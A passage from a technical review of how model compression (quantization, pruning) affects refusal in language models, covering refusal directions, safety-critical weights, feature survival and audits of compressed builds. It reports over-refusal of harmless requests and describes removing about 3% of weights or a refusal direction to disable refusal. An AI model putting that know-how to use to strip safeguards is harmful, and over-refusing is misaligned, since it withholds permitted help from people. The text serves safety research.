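Because nearly every prompt was refused, the directions' effects could differ only slightly. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker settings and report the same overall trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Results varied more in the other two models, where the direction for incomplete requests produced refusals on only 65% of the relevant prompts in Llama 3 and 50% in Qwen.

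A simple model explains how different directions can have similar effects. In this model, each category's direction combines a part shared by all categories with a part of its own, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the shared part is about 0.71 times as long as the whole direction, since 0.71² is about 0.5. Adding any category's direction therefore shifts the shared part by 71% of the full amount. However, removing one category's direction removes only half of the shared part of another category's signal, so refusals in that other category may survive.

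The removal results partly fit this picture. On a test that mixed the categories, removing any single category's direction stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals and 39% of Llama's, although removing one stopped 74% of Qwen's. Removing a direction computed from all eleven categories together stopped 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction nearly eliminated safety-related refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the low single-category figures, so those figures need some caution.

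The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared across refusal categories. These are separate networks trained to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. A small core of features was active across the categories, and a larger number were specific to particular topics or styles. Strengthening ten refusal features at a time increased refusals much more than strengthening ten random ones.

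Other studies also find directions that affect the style of refusal, but not all find such complete control. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds separate directions for refusals due to danger and refusals due to lack of knowledge. Adding either direction generally increases refusals, by amounts that vary considerably between model families. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), strengthening either of two components of Gemma-2-9B's refusal direction made the model refuse only 14% to 16% of 50 harmless questions. Random features of matched size produced no refusals in 150 trials, so the effect was specific to those components, but neither reliably caused refusal.

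Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, may occupy more dimensions than the refusal of harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that accounting for 80% of the activation variance takes substantially more directions for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. If a quantizer protected only one direction, the model might therefore still refuse blatantly harmful requests but change which harmless requests it refuses.

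The number of dimensions may also depend on how developers write their training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that refusal becomes concentrated because training examples so often begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets measures concentration with stable rank, which is 1 if a set of changes all lie along one direction and higher if they spread over several. If f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token, the stable rank of the training targets for that token is

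stable rank = 1/f

The effective number of refusal openings is 1 if every refusal opens the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common. In experiments on a 1-billion-weight OLMo model, more varied openings tended to increase the stable rank of the resulting activations and to make refusal depend less on any single direction. The result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that the dimensionality of refusal is not a fixed property of language models.

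### From activations to weights

Finding a direction in a model's activations does not reveal which weights produce it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for those weights in two Llama-2 chat models. They started from the loss L, which is low when the model gives a high probability to a safe reply to a harmful request. They then scored each weight W:

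I(W) = average of |W × ∂L/∂W|

The derivative ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. Multiplying it by W estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero.

Many of the weights that scored highest for safety were also essential to the model in general. Removing them destroyed refusal but also cut average accuracy on six general tasks from 0.58 to about 0.35. The researchers therefore calculated a second set of scores from ordinary instructions and took a set difference:

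safety-critical weights = (top q% for safety) − (top p% for general ability)

For example, if weights A, B and C rank highest for safety, and B and D rank highest for general ability, the safety-critical weights are A and C.

After trying many parameter settings, Wei and colleagues found sets containing less than 3% of the weights whose removal raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy stayed above 0.5. Splitting each weight matrix into simpler components, called ranks, and removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 (about 2.5%) had a similar effect.

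Even 3% of a 7-billion-weight model is about 200 million weights. Removing them is enough to break refusal, but other weights may also contribute to it. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, found a similarly small share in the same model but have not yet compared it with randomly chosen weights.

Studies disagree about how far safety can be separated from general ability. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) classified whole neurons and channels instead of single weights. They found that only 1.3% to 1.4% of these units served safety alone, while about 70% of the units in a Llama-2 chat model served both safety and general ability.

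In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no separate safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then trained the models further on either mathematics or harmful answers. Keeping only the changes along these directions preserved both new behaviours better than keeping only changes along random ones. When they trained on a mixture of the two and removed the changes along the main directions, mathematical ability and harmfulness both fell.

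This does not rule out the smaller sets that Wei and colleagues found, because the weights that safety training changes most may not include those a targeted search would select. But Ponkshe and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about protecting a "safety subspace", which is that its directions may be important for everything the model does, not safety in particular.

### What freezing safety-critical weights achieves

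Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training examples are harmless. If refusal were stored only in the safety-critical weights, freezing them should prevent this. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights that scored highest for safety and training the rest on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered afterwards.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
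|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing 9.6% of the weights during fine-tuning, about three times the share whose removal breaks refusal, made almost no difference. Freezing helped substantially only when the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples, and even then the model answered 23% of harmful requests with two thirds of its weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new routes around the original safety mechanism.

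Li and Kim had more success by freezing about 7.5% of neurons and channels. Fine-tuning raised the share of requests to which a Llama-2 model gave highly harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%, but only to 7.2% when the selected units were frozen. The benefit was proportionally smaller in a Llama 3 model trained on a different dataset, where freezing reduced the failure rate from 61% to 51%. Li and Kim trained for twice as many passes when units were frozen, so shorter training does not explain the improvement.

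These results suggest that protecting a small set of weights, as some mixed-precision schemes do, may miss some of the weights that refusal depends on. They do not show that such schemes would fail, because fine-tuning can keep adjusting the unfrozen weights towards a new goal until the model's behaviour changes, whereas rounding is not directed towards such a goal.

### Targeted edits and random damage

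The removal experiments can predict only part of what compression does to refusal. Removing the refusal direction puts the whole change along that direction, whereas a random error is spread across all directions. In a model with 4,096 channels, a random error would typically have to be about 64 times as large as the removed signal to change refusal by the same amount, though a much smaller one could flip a borderline refusal.

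The importance score estimates the effect of deleting a weight, but rounding only shifts the weight. If weights of 2.80 and 0.05 have the same derivative, the larger one scores 56 times as high. But if both share a rounding step of 0.20, rounding moves each by at most 0.10. Multiplying the derivative by the rounding error instead of the weight would give a better estimate for compression and could rank the weights differently.

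Other abilities are also vulnerable to targeted edits. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling three carefully chosen neurons in a 72-billion-weight model destroyed its general language ability. Showing that refusal is more fragile than other abilities therefore requires comparing them under the same untargeted damage, not just finding a few weights whose removal breaks refusal. Wei and colleagues came closest to this comparison when they removed weights at random. Removing 10% pushed general accuracy below 0.5, and safety also declined noticeably.

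## What compression changes inside the model

A few researchers have looked inside compressed models to see how such untargeted damage affects the refusal direction and other features. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes this work as preliminary and fragmented.

### The refusal direction after pruning and quantization

Chhabra and Khalili compressed two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They quantized each model with AWQ and with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method. They also pruned half the weights, using either Wanda or magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Because Wanda needs calibration text, they ran it once with harmful requests that the model had refused and once with ordinary instructions. They then computed a new refusal direction in each compressed copy.

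Every copy, including those that had become less safe, still had a single direction that passed the removal and addition tests. The best direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original in all four quantized copies, but in only one of the five pruned copies.

Chhabra and Khalili also measured the cosine similarity between the directions before and after compression. It was between 0.99 and 0.996 in the quantized copies but as low as 0.337 in the pruned ones. They measured safety only in the original models and the pruned copies, using 100 harmful requests.

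| Copy | Cosine with original direction | Plain requests answered | Requests with adversarial suffix answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2, Wanda, harmful calibration text | 0.351 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 2, Wanda, ordinary calibration text | 0.539 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 2, magnitude pruning | 0.337 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3, original | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3, Wanda, harmful calibration text | 0.732 | 1% | 4% |
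| Llama 3, Wanda, ordinary calibration text | 0.902 | 4% | 13% |

Chhabra and Khalili's results only partly support their conclusion that pruned models are less safe than quantized ones because pruning changes the refusal direction. In two pruned copies of Llama 2, the refusal direction has almost the same cosine similarity to the original, about 0.34 and 0.35, but one copy answered 60% of plain requests and the other 17%. Of the two Llama 3 copies, the one whose direction stayed closer to the original was less safe. The scoring also counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the 60% may be gibberish.

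The low similarities are also hard to interpret because most of them compare directions taken from different layers or token positions, which can differ even within an uncompressed model. The one pruned copy whose direction came from the same layer and token position as the original's had a similarity of 0.902. Chhabra and Khalili did not score the quantized copies, so their claim that those copies remained safe relies on earlier studies.

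### Four probes of copies that lost refusals

Kadadekar's follow-up measured refusal in quantized copies and then looked inside them. It covered six original models and eleven copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. In seven of the copies, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved, so ordinary checks would miss the danger. Kadadekar tested whether any of four internal measurements could identify these seven.

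The cosine similarity between the refusal directions of the original model and its compressed copy was above 0.97 for every copy, including a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points. The similarity did not differ detectably between dangerous copies and the rest. However, with only eleven compressed copies, a correlation would need to be about 0.6 or stronger to be statistically significant.

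Measuring the change in the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply was no more useful, nor was measuring the drift in its confidence more generally.

Finally, Kadadekar labeled as "safety-associated" the 5% of neurons in each examined layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the ratio was about the same in safe and dangerous copies, so it cannot explain why some copies stopped refusing harmful requests.

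The difference is also modest, equivalent to losing about half a bit of precision. The extra error may have little to do with safety, because neurons that respond strongly to any contrast, such as French versus English, might have larger weights and therefore larger errors. Comparing safety-associated neurons with neurons chosen in the same way for an unrelated topic would test this.

### How other features fare

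For comparison, *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study features in general, in both Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder converts a model's activations at one layer into a value for each feature in its dictionary. Most of these values are zero for any one token. The dictionary for Gemma has 16,384 features.

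Duan ran the original and the quantized model on the same 500,000 tokens and passed both sets of activations through the same encoder. This gave two readings per token for each feature: x from the original and y from the quantized copy. The survival score is the correlation between them,

c = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all tokens. A feature survives if its score is above 0.9. Features between 0.5 and 0.9 are blurred, and those below 0.5 are effectively destroyed. Duan counted only features active on more than one token in a thousand. The table shows the results for Gemma.

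| Bits per weight | Survived | Blurred | Destroyed | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Compressing to 6 bits blurred nearly half of the active features but raised perplexity by only 4%. Compressing to 7 bits blurred almost a fifth of the features, yet perplexity improved. So perplexity can miss widespread internal changes as well as changes to refusal.

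These percentages do not carry over directly to the 4-bit files that people download, because Duan used simple rounding with one scale for each output channel. Most practical formats are finer, with a separate scale for each small block of weights. The percentages also depend on the cutoff for counting a feature as surviving. In Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survive with a cutoff of 0.8, 62% with 0.9, and 44% with 0.95.

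Duan could use a feature's behaviour in the original model to predict whether it would survive at 6 bits. The best single predictor was peak activation, the highest value a feature reached on any token. In Gemma, 5% of the features in the quarter with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. This fits the theory that a feature's fragility depends on how strong its signal is relative to the noise.

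Once Duan controlled for activation strength, rare features survived compression as well as common ones, if not better. This counts against the idea that compression damages refusal because harmful requests are rare. However, the one-in-a-thousand cutoff excludes the rarest features, and Duan did not test any refusal features. If the refusal direction has high activation peaks on harmful requests, as seems plausible for a trained response, these results would predict that it survives.

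Duan also pruned both models until their perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit copies. Pruning and quantization damaged largely the same features. In Gemma, 79% of the features that failed to survive under at least one method failed under both. By contrast, Chhabra and Khalili found that pruning changes the refusal direction much more than quantization does. But they removed half of the weights, whereas Duan removed only 16% to 18% to match the perplexity. Some of the difference Chhabra and Khalili found between the methods may therefore reflect how much they compressed each model.

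In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) also found that 50% pruning rotates features more than 4-bit quantization does, in models that answer questions about images. To compare an original with its compressed copy, they trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models and gives each feature a direction in both. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the original shared 92% of features with the pruned copy and 76% with the quantized copy. But the average cosine similarity between a shared feature's two directions was 0.47 after pruning and 0.73 after quantization. The features came from the part of the model that processes images, and the comparison used only 672 sets of questions about colour and size, so these results may not be a good guide to refusal features.

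### Damaging the components behind refusal

Elluru and colleagues also tested whether compression harms refusal by damaging particular components. They used LLaVA-v1.6-13B and 420 pairs of harmful and harmless inputs. With activation patching, they replaced one component's activations on a harmful input with its activations on the matching harmless input, and measured how far this shifted the model between words like "Sorry" and words like "Sure".

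The projector, which converts image features into a form the language model can use, had the largest effect. Several attention and feed-forward parts in layers 13 to 19 had the next largest effects. If refusal is fragile in these components, damaging them should reduce refusals more than damaging others.

Pruning the highest-ranked components reduced refusals about as much as pruning random ones. The uncompressed model gave coherent refusals to 39.0% of harmful inputs. That rate fell to 32.5% when Elluru and colleagues pruned half of the weights in the 30 highest-ranked components, and to an average of 32.6% when they did the same to random sets of 30. Pruning only the projector left the rate at 35.8%, even though the projector had ranked first. Pruning the 51 components outside the top 30 reduced it to 27.7%, largely because 12.6% of the replies became incoherent.

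These results suggest that protecting components because they score highly on activation patching may not help. Patching shows that information about harm passes through a component, but the component may still pass it on after losing half its weights. Wanda makes this more likely because it keeps the weights that contribute most to a component's output. The results are therefore compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that removing a carefully chosen 3% of weights can destroy refusal.

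The comparison may also understate the importance of the top 30 components. If the random sets came from all 81 components, each would contain about eleven of the top 30 on average. The model refused fewer than half of the harmful inputs even before compression, so its refusal mechanism may be unlike that of a carefully trained chat model.

Quantizing the weights to 4 bits reduced coherent refusals from 39.0% to 33.9%. Pruning half of the weights throughout the model reduced them to 22.0%, and another 22.0% of replies were incoherent.

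### Recognizing danger at lower precision

A compressed model might stop refusing harmful requests because it no longer recognizes them as harmful, or it might still recognize them and comply anyway. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this recognition directly, just before the model begins its reply.

At each layer, they estimated which tokens the activations were making available for later output. They counted how many of the 100 highest-ranked tokens were on a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous", and how many were on a list of compliance words, such as "sure" and "step". They compared 313 harmful requests with 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. The recognition score is the chance that a random harmful request produces more safety words than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 means the model does not distinguish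 the two kinds of request, and 1 means it always does. The compliance score is the same measure for compliance words.

At 8 bits, the recognition score changed by no more than about 0.01 in any of the six models tested. The table shows what happened to four of them when their weights went from 16 bits to 4.

| Model | Recognition score | Compliance score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
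| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 0.662 → 0.675 | 2.2% → 2.2% |

Recognition fell noticeably only in the smallest model, while the compliance score rose in all four. None of the models answered more harmful requests at 4 bits, and all four refused slightly more often, although Prosvirnin and colleagues call increased compliance on dangerous prompts the main vulnerability of quantized models. The compliance words may be a poor measure of willingness to help, since a polite refusal can also offer to "provide" something else. Gemma, for example, had the highest compliance score but refused about 96% of harmful requests.

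Safety word counts can fall while the recognition score barely changes. In Qwen3-4B, the average number of safety words on harmful requests, summed over layers, fell 18%, from 442 to 364. It also fell on harmless requests, from 72 to 55, so the two groups remained almost perfectly separated. The danger signal weakened by this measure, but the refusal rate rose from 71% to 73%. Presumably the signal was still strong enough to trigger most refusals.

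One of the other two models was a version of Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed. At 4 bits, its recognition score rose from 0.593 to 0.679. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly erased the edit, much as it can undo unlearning. The evidence that rounding restored a safety mechanism is weak, however. The number of safety words fell on both harmful and harmless requests, and the score rose because the number fell further on the harmless ones. The quantized model still answered 87.5% of harmful requests, down from 90.4%, and its replies contained no standard refusals.

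### How a direction can survive while refusals are lost

Kadadekar's copies pose a puzzle, because some of them lost most of their refusals while their refusal directions hardly changed. One reason this is possible is that cosine similarity leaves out much of what determines a refusal. For an original direction r and a new direction r′,

cosine similarity = (r · r′) / (‖r‖ ‖r′‖)

Dividing by the two lengths removes the effect of any change in signal strength. Each direction is a difference between two averages, so any shift that is equal in both cancels out.

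Suppose a model refuses whenever the reading along its refusal direction is above 5. The reading averages 8 on harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 2 on harmless ones. The table shows four changes that would each leave the cosine similarity at 1.

| Change after compression | Harmful average | Harmless average | Threshold | Standard deviation | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
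| None | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.3% |
| Weaker signal | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| All readings shift down | 5 | −1 | 5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Higher threshold | 8 | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 50% |
| More variation between requests | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 15.9% |

Kadadekar suggests measuring the magnitude of the refusal direction in future work. This would detect the weaker signal, where the distance between the averages falls from 6 to 3, but not the other three changes, which leave that distance at 6.

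Averaging also hides errors that vary between requests. If these errors are independent, averaging over 128 requests, as Chhabra and Khalili did, makes them about eleven times smaller. The average direction can therefore look almost perfect even if the readings on individual requests are much noisier. In the margin model of Xu and colleagues, the noise on each request causes flips.

*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) studies compression of the prompt rather than the model, and shows that a signal along a fixed direction can disappear. The researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a compressed representation and measured the readings along one refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B. Harmful prompts that the models refused had strongly positive readings as full text, but after compression the readings fell close to those of prompts that the models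 did not refuse.

Later layers could also cause the loss. Chhabra and Khalili found their refusal directions in layers 12 to 14, but later layers continue to process the signal. In the vision-language model, the probability of refusal words on harmful inputs rose from 1.4% at layer 16 to 19.6% by layer 37. Compression damages those later layers too, so they could respond less strongly to an intact signal. The addition test might miss this, because it adds the whole refusal signal at once, which could be enough to trigger refusal even if the later layers now needed a moderately stronger signal.

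Damage can also accumulate when a decision depends on several features. *Saying, Not Knowing* proposes this to explain why quantized models can still write rare words that they can no longer define. Recognizing a disguised harmful request might fail the same way, since it also seems to draw on several signals.

Readings on individual requests would avoid some of the problems with cosine similarity, but they may not be enough to predict behaviour. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding shifted these readings both in two models whose refusal behaviour changed and in builds whose behaviour stayed the same.

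## Audits of compressed models

Anyone can test directly whether a compressed model refuses harmful requests, which measurements of its internals do not reliably predict. Auditors send the same requests to the original and compressed models and compare how often each refuses. Results range from almost no change to the loss of most refusals, sometimes for the same model compressed to about the same number of bits.

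### Good quality scores, fewer refusals

Kadadekar audited 51 versions of six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. Forty are in GGUF format, with about 2.5 to 16 bits per weight, and the rest are the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds whose refusal directions hardly changed. Kadadekar scored each version's quality on ordinary tasks such as summarizing and coding, and also tested it with 100 plain harmful requests, 120 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get around refusal), and questions that test truthfulness and social bias.

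In nine rows, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality rose or fell by no more than 2. Kadadekar calls these rows hidden dangers. The quality score in the table is BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
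| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ builds, which use about 4 bits per weight. Q4_K_M builds, which use about 4.85 bits, did much better. When another language model judged the replies, refusal rates changed by at most 2.73 points (six of the 220 harmful prompts) for Q4_K_M, compared with 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Kadadekar still advises against treating the format as safe by default, because one of the six Q4_K_M builds failed the audit's checks for deployment.

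Kadadekar also looked for a quality measure that tracked safety. All 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. A quality threshold that worked for one model could therefore fail for another.

Perplexity is also a poor guide to how compression changes a model's safety behaviour. Of the three models that Kaya compared, Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest rise in perplexity at 4 bits, about 4%, against about 15% for Qwen2.5-3B. Yet its behaviour changed the most when it was free to begin its own replies. It complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. When Xu and colleagues compressed the attention cache instead of the weights, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

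Some researchers have proposed measures that compare a build with its original more closely. Rababah, Akcora and Leung (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, measure how far the questions that two versions answer correctly overlap, which can reveal changes that equal accuracy hides. Felicio recommends total variation, which compares the probabilities p and q that the two versions give to each possible next token:

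total variation = ½ × Σ |p − q|

Averaged over many tokens, the total variation distance between the original and altered models' next-token probabilities was close to the share of next-token choices that flipped. The median ratio between the two was 1.05 across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is less reliable for comparing results from different models and texts. KL was lower for the compressor that changed more decisions in 11% of such comparisons, while total variation was lower for that compressor in 1%. But an accurate estimate of flips in mathematics problems and encyclopedia articles does not show how a model will begin its reply to a harmful request.

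### How scoring affects the losses

Measured refusal rates depend on how auditors recognize a refusal. *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from the Banterhearts research project, covers the same 51 rows and gives the same headline figures as Kadadekar's paper. Its refusal rates count only replies that match one of about 15 phrasings, so a model that declines in other words is recorded as complying. The GPTQ build of Phi-2 refused 3.2% of requests by this method but 41.9% when a language model judged the replies. For the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points by phrase matching and 44 by the language model's judgments.

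The difference between the keyword and judge figures also affects how the loss can be explained. By keyword, that Llama build went from refusing 93.6% of requests to 25.5%, a loss of 73% of its refusals. A single threshold with symmetric noise allows a loss of at most half, so it can't account for the keyword figure, but the judge's figure is within that limit.

Compression also seems to change how models word their refusals. Kadadekar found that dangerous builds tended to lose their stock opening phrase and use more varied ones, which makes a keyword list more likely to miss a refusal. A screen based on four features of refusal wording flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed rows as low risk. Kadadekar tuned the screen on the same rows, so it may work less well elsewhere.

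Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, used human judgements to estimate how far keyword scoring undercounts refusals. They tested eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion weights on 520 harmful requests, at 16 bits, at 8 bits, and in a 4-bit format called NF4. Two people labelled 100 replies, chosen partly to include known scoring failures. A typical keyword list found only a third of the refusals to harmful requests, partly because some models typed "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the list used a straight one. A corrected list found 80%, and a specialized classifier, WildGuard, found 95%.

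Scored with the corrected list, the refusal rate across the eight models fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. Abbas and colleagues used the human labels to adjust for scoring errors and estimated that refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful answers rose by 2.6. The 1-point difference was made up of replies that neither refused nor gave harmful help.

The adjustment assumes that scoring errors are equally common at both precisions, and the human sample is too small to confirm this. If the error rates differed by 2.6 points in one direction, the estimated rise in harmful answers would disappear. But WildGuard's unadjusted scores show a 3.9-point rise, so some loss seems likely, though the average is far smaller than the largest losses in Kadadekar's table.

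### Differences in software

Kadadekar's comparison also mixes the effects of rounding with those of software. The GGUF series, including the baselines, ran in llama.cpp, while the AWQ builds ran in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ builds in AutoGPTQ. If these programs formatted the prompts differently, the result would appear in the audit as an effect of compression.

The quality scores are somewhat suspicious because the two worst Llama builds scored more than 8 points above their original, and rounding should not normally improve a model's answers. The scores came from separate, ordinary tasks, which rules out Banterhearts' suggestion that quality rose because the models were giving full answers to harmful requests instead of short refusals. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) shows that the project combined quality scores from several earlier and later runs. A change of set-up between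 runs could explain the higher quality scores and perhaps part of the fall in refusals.

### Churn without compression

Even a perfectly matched comparison would find some flips that compression did not cause. Computers add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests they process together. A different order gives a slightly different result, which can reverse a very close decision.

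Blagojevich and Sunderland measured this noise floor on 2,400 questions for each of two decision models, which choose one option from a fixed set. They changed one thing at a time. In the table, a kernel is the low-level routine that carries out a particular calculation.

| Change | Decisions flipped, 9B model | Decisions flipped, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with identical settings | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
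| Different engine, still 16 bits | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Batches of 8 requests instead of 1 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Different kernel | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| 8-bit GGUF (Q8_0) | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| 4-bit GGUF (Q4_K_M) | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| 4-bit NVIDIA format (NVFP4) | 5.79% | 5.67% |

At 4 bits, churn was roughly four to seven times the largest effect from any other source. At 8 bits, the GGUF builds were barely distinguishable from the noisiest restarts, which were of NVFP4 builds. Restarts in llama.cpp changed nothing.

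Refusals can be much noisier. Abbas and colleagues gave SmolLM2-1.7B the same 520 harmful requests in two different orders, which changed which requests were batched together. They used keywords to classify each reply as refusal or compliance. At 16 bits, one reply's classification changed between the two orders. With LLM.int8(), which rounds activations as well as weights, 35 changed. Of these, 15 were refusals only in the first order and 20 only in the second. In both orders, the overall refusal rate was 9 to 10 percentage points higher at 8 bits than at 16, so the average effect was fairly stable even though individual decisions were not. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, NF4, which leaves activations at 16 bits, was no more sensitive to batching than the original model.

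Randomness in how a model picks its words causes further flips. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four uncompressed models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. Between 18% and 28% of prompts got both refusals and compliant replies. These percentages are not comparable with the churn between two versions. If a model refuses a prompt 99% of the time, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 runs will comply, but only a 2% chance that two runs will disagree. Auditors can avoid this source of noise by having the model always pick the most likely token.

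Churn also determines how many prompts an audit needs. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula for comparisons in which both versions answer the same questions. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, an audit can reliably detect a net change of about

2.8 × √(churn / number of prompts)

With 220 prompts and 20% churn (the share of prompts whose result changes after compression), a prompt-by-prompt comparison can reliably detect a change as small as 8.4 points. Detecting a 2-point change at 10% churn would take about 1,960 prompts. Banterhearts gives 18.3 points as the smallest effect its tests could reliably detect, and four of the nine hidden dangers are drops smaller than that. Comparing the replies prompt by prompt might establish those drops too.

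### Small models, faulty builds and weak training

The largest losses in Kadadekar's audit were in small models. In the Banterhearts figures for all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds, the refusal rate fell by an average of about 52 percentage points in models with fewer than 3 billion weights and about 17 points in the others. But size cannot fully explain the losses, because the smallest model kept its refusals in other 4-bit formats.

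| Build of Llama 3.2 1B | Change in refusal rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| NF4 | −0.4 | Abbas and colleagues |
| Q4_K_M | −3.1 | Banterhearts |
| AWQ | −61.8 | Kadadekar |
| GPTQ | −68.2 | Kadadekar |

These results are not perfectly comparable, partly because Abbas and colleagues used only plain harmful requests, whereas more than half of Kadadekar's were jailbreak prompts. Still, a gap this large suggests that the particular AWQ and GPTQ builds, or how they were run, mattered more than the number of bits.

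AWQ itself does not usually destroy refusal. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ. They collected about 322,000 responses and used six language models to judge them. For seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often against the 4-bit build than against the original, and sometimes less often. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe of the nine before compression, where the success rate of attacks rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

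Temperature was a bigger risk than quantization in this study. At the highest setting, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53% in vulnerable models, even though the average success rate of attacks changed only modestly. Combining quantization with high temperature generally did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

Weak safety training may explain some other losses. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, SmolLM2-1.7B refused only 63% of harmful requests at 16 bits, and its refusal rate fell by 18.5 percentage points at 4 bits. The rates of two similarly sized models that had refused over 98% changed by less than a point. This fits the idea that models with narrow margins lose more refusals. But it does not explain the collapse of Llama 3.2 1B in Kadadekar's audit, since that model had refused 93.6% of requests before compression, as judged by keyword.

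Earlier audits also produced mixed results. Hong and colleagues (2024) examined eight aspects of trustworthiness in larger models and found moderate quantization mostly harmless, according to Abbas and colleagues. Kharinaev and colleagues later found safety losses that depended on the model and partly on the quantization method.

### Refusal compared with other decisions

An audit has to measure other behaviours in the same builds to show that refusal is especially fragile. Abbas and colleagues did this for all eight models. The table shows how many decisions flipped between the 16-bit and NF4 builds. HaluEval tests whether a model chooses a correct answer over a made-up one, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and BBQ tests for social bias.

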